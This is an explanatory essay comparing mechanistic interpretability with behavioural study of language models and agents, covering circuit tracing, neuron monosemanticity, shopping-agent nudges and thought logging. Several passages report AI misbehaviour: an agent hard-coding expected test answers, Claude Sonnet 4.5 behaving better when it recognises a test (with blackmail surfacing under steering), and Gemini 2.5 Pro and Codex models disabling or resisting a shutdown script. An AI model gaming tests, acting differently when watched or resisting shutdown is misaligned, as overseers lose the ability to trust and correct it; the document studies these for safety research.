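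This is about as good an explanation as researchers have for any step of reasoning in a commercial language model. It identifies an intermediate conclusion that never appears in the output and predicts what will happen if one changes that conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues leave parts of the answer unexplained, such as how the weights came to store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Using the same technique, the researchers found that features for possible rhymes were already active at the break between the lines. According to TIME, they had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. The learned algorithm planned several words ahead in this case, although people sometimes infer from the training objective that a language model cannot plan.

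Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from these successes, and even in those the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The Dallas result shows that a language model can contain a procedure people can read, but it is poor evidence of how often models do. Several generations of larger models have also since overtaken the one they studied.

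Kästner and Crook anticipate the complaint that such work cannot keep pace with new models. They reply that researchers look for patterns and don't have to inspect every parameter, that the same patterns often recur within a network, and that findings about one language model may carry over to others. They also expect computers to take over part of the work. These replies are plausible, but they acknowledge that only the research itself can show whether they are right.

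### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the InceptionV1 studies and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces long extracts in his newsletter thezvi, quotes him as saying that he helped propose superposition and has come to think it mostly wrong.

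His main example is the cat-and-car neuron of InceptionV1, which he and his co-workers described in 2020 as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now says the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains excite it too, while round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

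Earlier accounts had considered this kind of explanation and rejected it. Another LessWrong post, *what are polysemantic neurons*, considers the possibility that the neuron might represent "sleekness". If so, images generated to excite it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, but the post reports that such experiments had produced only cats and cars. If the neuron also responds to pool tables, either that report was mistaken or the experiments were too narrow.

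Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until one realises that Italy produces all of them. But an ingenious person can find something in common among almost any five things, so a description is useful only if it predicts which new inputs will excite the neuron and which won't. The V-shape description does this fairly well. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron it describes doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The evidence would be more convincing still if one person wrote the description and another, who hadn't seen the neuron's responses, chose the test images.

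Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that look mixed is recursive generalization, his term for a neuron starting with one pattern and adding related ones during training. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition would also put several patterns on one neuron, but because they rarely occur together, not because they are related.

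The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole appears to be one of the two directions in which a neuron can act. In models like Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the sign reverses what the neuron adds to the model's running list of numbers. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about a different experiment, treats the two directions separately. It records a model's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons is pushed up and then down, for a total of 884,736 replies. Counting poles makes a high score easier to get, because a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative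 counts as two poles with one job each. If neurons were counted instead, that neuron could reasonably be called polysemantic.

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. That year, Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They then tested how well each description alone predicted its neuron's activations, and 1.7% of the descriptions passed a demanding threshold. The two figures concern different models, and the 1.7% counts neurons while the 90% counts poles. They also measure different things, since a neuron can have one main function even if nobody has a description good enough to predict its activations. Mowshowitz, who admires the essay, also says the change from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like improvement.

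For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself to have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, the sampling error should be within about four percentage points. The network has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both. No published result yet shows how much each contributed.

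Cammarata has promised a more detailed technical companion paper, including similar results from Kimi K3, a much larger model. It had not appeared when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered the dispute. HeadTopics reported after the 30 October revision that the findings had not been peer reviewed. Until others can inspect the audit, the 90% figure is one researcher's estimate, from a company whose business is interpretability.

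### What the critics dispute

One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history", but several interpretability specialists were much less excited. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said it was interesting but did not much change the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he complained that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

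The two men may agree about what a given neuron responds to and disagree about whether that amounts to one job or several. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an automated method that sorts the inputs that excite a neuron into clusters by meaning. In one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found an average of about five clusters per neuron. A neuron with five clusters might still have one main job if they are all variants of a single idea, like "diy" and "do it yourself", but they might also be five unrelated things. Telling which is the case would require a standard for relatedness that doesn't depend on the investigator's imagination.

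Nanda's other objection is that neurons can have effects in combination. Hindustan Times reports his deliberately silly example, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron that represents socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and larger combinations are far more numerous. Nobody could check them all, so a complete list of what each neuron does would not guarantee that researchers had noticed everything the network can do.

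Cammarata gives a partial answer by comparing the work to a crossword, in which each solved clue constrains the others. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that researchers pay less attention to what a neuron detects and more to what it lets through to the rest of the network. This brings his view closer to that of Kästner and Crook, who think the parts matter because of how they work together.

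Others doubt that the project can succeed even in principle. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he did not expect anyone to ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, though he thought researchers could get some interesting clues. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes him as hoping instead for systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret. If Cammarata's audit holds up, it would count against the more pessimistic versions of this view.

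It would also make the first stage of the method take less work, since researchers could often start from the neurons themselves instead of training an autoencoder to find features. They would still need the later stages. If one neuron in Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented only Texas, Lindsey and colleagues would still have had to trace its connections to "Austin" and swap it for California before they could say that the model had used it to answer the question.

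## The view that behaviour is what should be studied

People increasingly give language models jobs such as booking travel or fixing a bug. Developers call a model that does such a job an agent. It reads a web page or a file, acts, sees what has changed, and chooses its next action. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt explains one word of output, but an agent may take dozens of actions, and what it encounters depends on the website as well as on the model's weights. Some researchers therefore think we should study agents mainly by watching what they do and by changing their surroundings to see how they respond.

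In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed the study of machine behaviour as a new field of science, and a recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still introduces the subject with their article. They wanted researchers to study machines roughly as ethologists study animals, partly because an AI system's source code, even when outsiders can get it, may not be enough to predict what the system will do. Another reason was that the people studying these systems were mostly the people who had built them. Builders tended to check whether a system did its job, and few had any training in behavioural experiments.

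Rahwan and colleagues borrowed a scheme from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who held that a full explanation of an animal's behaviour covers its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. For a program that trades shares, these would be how it picks a trade, how it learned to, what its owners gain, and why other firms copied it. The founders of the field therefore still saw a place for studying mechanisms, but they thought computer scientists had already made good progress on mechanism and development, and had paid less attention to function and evolutionary history.

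### What a score leaves out

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, begin with two human negotiators who each win the same discount for a client. One listens carefully and finds values both sides share, while the other makes threats. The client would rate them equally if she looked only at the discount, but she would probably want to know how they got it before sending either back to the same supplier.

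Behavioural scientists call this equifinality, meaning that different processes lead to the same end. Developers mostly judge agents by their scores on fixed tasks, and Cherep, Singh and Maes think these scores hide similar differences. In one of their examples, two agents are asked to fix a bug and are scored on whether their code passes a set of tests. One agent finds the cause of the bug. The other writes the answers the tests expect into the code. Both pass, but the second agent's program will fail for a customer whose case isn't tested. Cherep, Singh and Maes also give a real example from robotics, in which researchers restricted a controller to two commands, fully on and fully off. It did as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such abrupt commands can damage a physical robot.

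They state the problem formally. Let π be an agent's policy, which is its way of choosing an action in each situation. Let M(π) be its score, and let φ(π) be the property we care about, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify φ if there are two policies for which

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂).

A behavioural test adds another measurement, B, which researchers derive from the record of what the agent did. It should satisfy

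φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂).

For the negotiators, M is the discount, φ is persuasion or intimidation, and B might be the number of threats in a transcript. The condition means that two agents with the same B always have the same φ. This is demanding, because a negotiator who threatened people only by raising an eyebrow would have the same B as the polite one but a different φ. Researchers can establish that a measurement separates the agents they have tested, but they can't be sure that it would separate every other pair.

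Cherep, Singh and Maes want automatic ways to infer an agent's strategy from its sequence of actions, because reading the records by hand is slow and subjective. They also want realistic environments in which an experimenter can change one thing at a time, since two agents may differ only under certain conditions. One could tell the negotiators apart, for example, by giving them an opponent who has nothing to fear from threats. The three researchers also want more studies of agents that interact with one another, because a cautious agent might start taking risks once it has competitors.

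### Building a test

Suppose an experimenter knows that she has one of the two small XOR networks described earlier. She can find out which one without seeing any weights by setting both inputs to 0.5, where the networks' outputs differ. Choosing a test is harder with a language model. She can start by writing down two explanations of what the model does and looking for a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

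Xiao and Yu (2026), for example, asked in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* whether agents that have been searching in the wrong place tend to carry on there, as people often do with a failing project. If an agent does carry on, the wasted work may be the reason, or any long record of earlier work, whatever it contains, may make a model less likely to change direction.

The researchers used a program to generate small fictional worlds, each with at most a few dozen short documents, so that agents could not rely on facts from their training. In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One trail of four documents leads from the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail goes through the organising committee and never reaches the answer. Before an agent started work, the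 researchers gave it a record of ten earlier steps along the second trail. In a control condition, the record had the same layout and nearly the same length but showed ten searches for irrelevant documents. In a third condition, the agent had no record. The researchers counted an agent as having switched trails if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the trail that leads to the answer.

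| Earlier record | Prediction if only length matters | Prediction if only the dead end matters | How often Qwen3-Next switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Often | Often | 100% |
| Ten neutral steps | Less often | Often | 87% |
| Ten dead-end steps | As often as after neutral steps | Less often | 23.5% |

Without the row for neutral steps, either the long record or the dead end could explain the drop from 100% to 23.5%. That row shows that the long record accounts for 13 of the 76.5 percentage points and the dead end for the remaining 63.5.

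The researchers also needed many trials, because an agent can switch or fail to switch by chance. They ran up to 200 worlds under each condition. With 200 trials, the margin of error on a figure of 23.5% is about six percentage points, but with ten trials it would be about 26.

Qwen3-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was an extreme case. Eight other models also went through all three conditions. The dead end had a smaller effect on seven of them, between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and almost no effect on the eighth. The effect was 15 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

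Psychologists sometimes explain why people keep putting money into failing projects by saying that they feel responsible for the original decision. Xiao and Yu tested for a similar effect in AI agents by describing identical earlier steps either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference between the two conditions in any model. Calling the agents' behaviour a sunk-cost bias may be convenient, but this explanation doesn't seem to carry over from humans.

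One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers made up the records. In an exploratory version, the agents followed the wrong trail themselves. Many trials ended before the agent had a fair chance to switch, and agents that had the chance usually switched.

Xiao and Yu also logged every search and every document an agent opened, which is the kind of evidence that Cherep, Singh and Maes want to use. In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Compared with trials without the suggestion, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 21.2 points for GLM-5. The rate at which Luna's searches found evidence for the right answer also fell, by 55.5 points. GLM-5 found that evidence just as often as it did without the suggestion and opened it almost as often, but still gave more wrong answers. Luna's errors seem to start with its searches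 and GLM-5's after it has read the evidence, a difference that the final answers alone could not show.

These logs can locate a fault without showing its cause. When the researchers told agents to look for evidence against their leading guess, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened such evidence hardly any more often than before. Another model, MiniMax M2.5, opened more of it and became less accurate. The instruction probably changed what GLM-5 did between reading the evidence and answering, which a log of searches doesn't record.

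### Agents that go shopping

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had already tried this kind of research in an online shop. Their software rewrites the shop's web pages before the agent sees them. In each trial, the agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and was told to put the best one in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten short sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" They placed each sentence under one product, under the other, or under neither, for a total of 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the trials with products that had the same customer rating, and again after making the prices equal too.

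They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. The newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. Thirty people also chose between the ordinary pairs. The table shows how much a product's chance of being chosen rose, in percentage points, when it carried one of the sentences.

| | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
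| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more easily swayed than people. Averaged over ratings, prices, viewing order and added sentences, every model responded more strongly than the human participants. But on the added sentences alone, only eight of the 17 models exceeded the human figure for the same pairs. The most striking numbers come from conditions in which no people took part, and a strong response in those conditions isn't obviously a bias. If two products have the same price and rating, and one is an expert reviewer's top pick, a sensible shopper might well choose that one.

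Later work gives their conclusion some support. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models from three companies responded more strongly to such nudges in a shopping task than people did in the earlier study it was modelled on. Setting the models to deliberate more did not remove the effect.

The shop experiment is more convincing about what agents respond to. When ratings were equal, OpenAI's o3 was 83.3 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. It might have been reacting to the price or to something that often accompanies a low price, such as a plainer description. To find out, the researchers made the displayed prices equal and changed nothing else. If the descriptions had been responsible, o3 should have kept choosing the products that used to be cheaper. It no longer showed a significant preference for them,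 so it had been responding to the price.

With ordinary pairs, o3 was 77.6 points more likely to choose the product with the higher rating, and price mattered much less. Price became decisive when the ratings were equal, and the added sentences had their largest effect when the prices were equal too. Cherep and colleagues infer that many agents rank cues and turn to a lower one when the higher ones don't settle the choice. This is a hypothesis about the algorithm, Marr's middle level, and they reached it without examining any activations. Other models behaved quite differently; GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, was about 89 points more likely to choose whichever product it saw first. Scoring agents only on whether they completed a purchase would have given no reason to prefer o3.

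### Complex systems and their parts

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability think studying a model's smallest parts is the wrong way to explain results like these. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence one another weakly and the effects don't simply add up. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting with their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by tracing the activity of neurons.

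They also argue that an explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to follow must leave out many exceptions. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. The omissions matter because AI systems are often at their most dangerous in exceptional cases.

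Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports their view. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they slightly changed the format of the task, those neurons explained the model's behaviour less well. In 2025, the company gave lower priority to its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

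The length argument is a good argument against trying to sum up a whole model in a paragraph, but most explanations are narrower. The account of the Dallas prompt leaves out nearly everything else about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers could still use it to predict the effect of swapping Texas for California.

The argument does not support studying behaviour alone either. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules, but they measure the pressure, temperature and humidity of the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a similar approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to change what the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott call this top-down because it starts from large patterns instead of neurons and circuits. But it still involves reading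 and editing the model's internal representations, which Xiao and Yu did not need to do.

People who want mechanistic explanations can accept much of this, because such explanations don't have to reduce everything to its smallest components. Kästner and Crook's components can be much larger than a neuron. In Rahwan and colleagues' scheme, a mechanism extends outside the program, since it depends on both an algorithm and its environment. For example, how a driverless car changes lanes depends partly on how accurately its sensors detect objects and how well its steering responds. Similarly, a mechanistic explanation of why GPT-5 chose a best seller could include the fact that the two prices on the page were the same.

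### Trust without looking inside

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers point out that people have always dealt with black boxes. Nobody can inspect a colleague's 100 billion neurons, but colleagues still predict one another and cooperate. They ask for reasons, pose what-if questions, and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Chater and Myers think we should question AI systems in the same way, and keep doing so after the systems are released.

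Chater and Myers accept that a language model's account of its own reasoning may have little to do with the computation that produced its answer, but they say that people are not so different. Psychologists have found that people often make up plausible reasons for choices whose real causes they cannot observe. We can still trust one another because we check what people tell us. Similarly, Cherep and colleagues analysed the reasons their shopping agents wrote down, but treated the controlled trials as better evidence of what had influenced the agents.

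Chater and Myers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people. People share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. If a colleague has been careful with small sums for a year, we expect her to be careful with a large one, and we know from long experience of other people what might make her behave differently. We have much less basis for such predictions about a language model. Chater and Myers also concede that a capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or might be trying to deceive us.

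### Inputs nobody has tested

That concession leads to the main objection to relying on behavioural tests. A model may behave differently on inputs that researchers haven't tried. In the shopping experiment, someone who had tested o3 only on ordinary pairs would have concluded that sales talk influenced it no more than it influences people. But a small change, making the ratings and prices equal, made the effect six times as large.

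Other agents can also affect how a model behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that models with unchanged weights behaved differently alone than among other agents, and suggested that even the ranking of models may depend on the setting. A model might also change its behaviour because it detects that it is being tested.

A behavioural test exposed the change in o3, as supporters of such tests can point out, but somebody had to think of equalising the prices. Cherep, Singh and Maes cite a related warning from the primatologist Frans de Waal that an animal may have an ability even if an experiment fails to find it.

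A better defence is that researchers can generalise from a hypothesis about the agent's strategy instead of from a count of its past choices. Suppose o3 compares ratings first, then prices, and gives weight to sales talk mainly when those are level. Researchers would then expect a "best seller" label to affect its choice between two hotels very little if one has a much higher rating, but a lot if their ratings and prices are the same. They can predict this even though the experiment included no hotels.

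The predictions could be wrong, because o3 might use a different procedure for travel. Evidence from inside the model would help show whether it does. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) suggests that behavioural scientists should vary an agent's goals, memory and surroundings, while AI researchers find out which internal representations make a pattern of behaviour last. If researchers found activations in o3 that compare ratings, and showed by intervention that its choices between products and between hotels both depend on them, they would have a better reason to expect the same strategy in both. OpenAI has not released o3's weights, so outsiders can't look for those activations, but they can test the predictions by giving o3 hotels to choose from.

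## The views that join the two

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its behaviour and its internals together, and there are at least three proposals for how to do this. Iwan Williams and other philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen say that anyone looking for a mechanism needs both kinds of study, so the two were never really rivals. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cares more about whether a study helps with a chosen task than about which kind it is. The philosopher David Chalmers wants to use both kinds of evidence to work out what a system believes and what it is trying to do.

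They would look for different things in GPT-4's trouble counting a list of 29 letters. Williams would want an account of the model's internal steps that also fits its pattern of errors. Nanda's team might settle for any method that reliably predicted or prevented the wrong counts. Chalmers would ask whether the model had judged that there were 30 letters, or had represented the right number and answered "30" anyway.

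### Behaviour in the search for mechanisms

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, start from the idea that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so researchers have to describe the phenomenon before they can explain it. "GPT-4 miscounts letters" would be a poor description because it leaves out what researchers needed a behavioural experiment to show, that GPT-4 did much better when the answer was a common number.

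Behaviour also helps to rule out mechanisms. A model that kept a running tally and occasionally miscounted should do slightly worse on 30 letters than on 29. GPT-4 did far better on 30, so a tally can't be the whole explanation. Williams and colleagues recommend such tests, which look for odd cases, patterns of breakdown and the "signatures" of particular algorithms. They also point out that mechanistic researchers already rely on behaviour whenever they intervene. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento", which is how they knew the swap had worked.

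Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, reach a similar position from the behavioural side. They think researchers look down on prompting because they confuse prompt science with prompt engineering. Prompt engineering looks for the wording that gets the best results from a model. Prompt science varies a model's inputs to discover regularities in its outputs, and makes claims that could turn out to be false, such as that adding "let's think step by step" raises scores in mathematics. Changing a prompt is then an intervention, like changing an activation, but at a different point in the system.

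One of their examples is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and co-workers found that a model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but much worse with other shifts. With one cipher, it could decode text but had trouble encoding it. A general procedure for moving letters along the alphabet should work about equally well in all these cases. The results suggest that the model learned something narrower, and a researcher studying its internals can use them to choose which prompts to compare.

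In terms of Marr's levels, Holtzman and Tan think prompting is best at showing what a model does and why, while internal study is best at showing how the network carries it out. Both can help identify the algorithm. Internal study is better at detecting small differences in processing, such as those between networks that learned different strategies for the same clock-face sums. Prompting is easier to use on large models, and it can show researchers what to look for. For example, researchers noticed that transformers copied earlier text before they described induction heads, the attention components that help with the copying.

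Holtzman and Tan also make two stronger claims that are less well supported. They say that interpretability has largely confirmed hypotheses people already had, but Lindsey and colleagues had not expected to find Claude planning its rhymes ahead. They also say that language models, unlike people, are not subject to observer effects, but within months Anthropic had a model that behaved better when it recognised a test.

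### More than one correct breakdown

Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that every network has one true set of parts. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same model, a feature often splits into several narrower ones. Many treat this as a problem because they expect there to be a correct list of features, but Williams and colleagues think there may be no such list. A biologist can likewise treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither description is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues use the same point to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had called mechanistic interpretability reductionist.

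Explanatory pluralism is the philosophical view that scientists often need several models of the same thing, suited to different aims. For example, a small autoencoder might find a single feature for Texas in a language model, while a larger one finds separate features for Texan cities, politics and food. The single feature may be enough to predict what happens when researchers swap Texas for California in a question about state capitals. An engineer who wants to stop the model recommending Texan barbecue without damaging its knowledge of geography would need the separate features.

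These two breakdowns don't conflict, because the finer one only adds detail. Explanations conflict when they predict different results from the same experiment. After the Texas swap, a pluralist, like anyone else, can reject the idea that Claude relied only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin. Williams and colleagues say researchers should judge a breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

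However, the best breakdown for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. One might predict a model's answers to ordinary requests more accurately, while another gives engineers better control over its answers to dangerous ones. Pluralism explains why there are two accounts of the model, but Williams and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them if they disagree about how it will respond to a new kind of request. Somebody deciding whether to release the model would have to try the request or check which breakdown had done better on similar ones.

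### Choosing methods by results

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's priority is to help the arrival of AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, go well, so it now tries to solve problems that bear on this by whatever methods work.

One reason for the change is that newer models do more of the things that worry safety researchers, so there is more to study directly. The other is disappointment, partly because sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly and the team sees no sign that the error will go away. Also, when a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate, making the disabled one look less important than it was. Models increasingly work through long stretches of sampled text and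 use tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. The team's impression is that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that nobody has made much progress on.

The team also thinks it had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024, it judged autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before a model counted as understood. The team learned more when it tested a prediction that classifiers built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, and found that they mostly didn't.

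The team now recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, and then a "proxy task", which they can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests for misbehaviour, the model's rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers wanted to see what it would do otherwise, so they looked for a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition. In the simplest version of the technique, one runs the model on two contrasting prompts, one that suggests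 a test and one that suggests real use, and subtracts:

v = h(test) − h(real), and then h′ = h − αv,

where h is the list of activations at some layer, v is called a steering vector, and α sets how strongly to apply it. With a vector made from a single pair of prompts, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The original behavioural test had given a misleading result, and the researchers were able to improve it without understanding most of what was happening inside the model.

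In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without needing its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that the cause was confusion rather than a drive for self-preservation, since it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. The explanation may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification.

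### Usefulness and truth

A proxy task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect. Usefulness is then a fair test of truth, because a false hypothesis will usually predict the wrong effect. On other tasks, a method can more easily succeed for the wrong reasons. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie from models that don't write such statements. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong response that broadly supports the new approach, calls this the approach's main risk, because the harder people work to improve a score, the more likely it is to stop measuring what they intended.

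The 8% figure has a similar weakness. It is evidence of how the model behaves outside tests only if subtracting v removed the model's recognition of the test and little else. If v also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the blackmail. The team doubts that this happened but says that researchers need to check for it. There is some reason for caution, because subtracting several other vectors also stopped the model from saying that it was being tested but did not lead it to commit blackmail. So an auditor who finds a vector that stops the model from saying this may still not know how the model would behave in real use.

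The way researchers find a feature can also affect how much a successful intervention on it proves. In a project the team supervised, researchers using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up found features that seemed to be active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. By changing these features, they could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. Anyone who searched for a vector with this effect could probably find one. The team considers these features better evidence than such a vector because the method that found them made no reference to refusing to answer.

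*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if the field judges work both by what it explains and by what it changes, the second criterion will crowd out the first. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that part of the field should do open-ended research, though its members disagree about how much. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead", but the team's post says only that full reverse engineering should be one bet among several.

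An explanation's usefulness seems a good substitute for its truth when a rival explanation would have led researchers to expect failure, but not when several explanations would have led them to the same success.

### A log of beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that people need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. A model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Philosophers call beliefs and goals propositional attitudes, since each combines a proposition with a stance towards it.

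Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging. The idea is to build a program that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its most important attitudes over time. He illustrates it with a chess move. Here are two possible logs, in a similar form, for players who have been offered a queen as bait:

| Entry | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game | I capture as many pieces as possible |
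| Judgement | If I take the queen, I will win (80% confident) | If I take the queen, I will have captured another piece (100% confident) |
| Goal | I take the queen | I take the queen |
| Action | Takes the queen | Takes the queen |

An opponent who saw only this move could not tell the players apart. She could learn more by giving each player a choice between checkmate and an undefended pawn, since the first should choose checkmate and the second should take the pawn. Someone with access to the players' internals could look for states that correspond to the two goals, and alter one to see whether that player's move changed.

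Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance also ascribes goals to a chess computer, but without looking inside it. Chalmers prefers the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 approach of trying to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. For a neural network, these would include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers doesn't want the project to depend on whether AI systems have minds, so he allows for attitudes in a broader sense, in which even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

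### What makes an entry correct

Chalmers draws on two principles from philosophical theories of what mental states represent. Under the information principle, a state represents something if it reliably occurs with that thing. Under the use principle, a state represents something if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Many theories now combine the two, because the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

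An experiment with the board game Othello shows how the study of mechanism and the study of behaviour can be combined. Kenneth Li and co-workers trained a network on the game and then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. One probe could detect whether there was a black piece on the square e4, which satisfies the information principle. To test whether the network also used this information, the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece on e4, and the network chose moves that suited a white piece. They had to alter the network's internals to make the change and then observe its moves to see the effect.

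In another experiment, researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But after this kind of edit, a model does not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The log entry "believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would predict the travel advice correctly but the completion wrongly.

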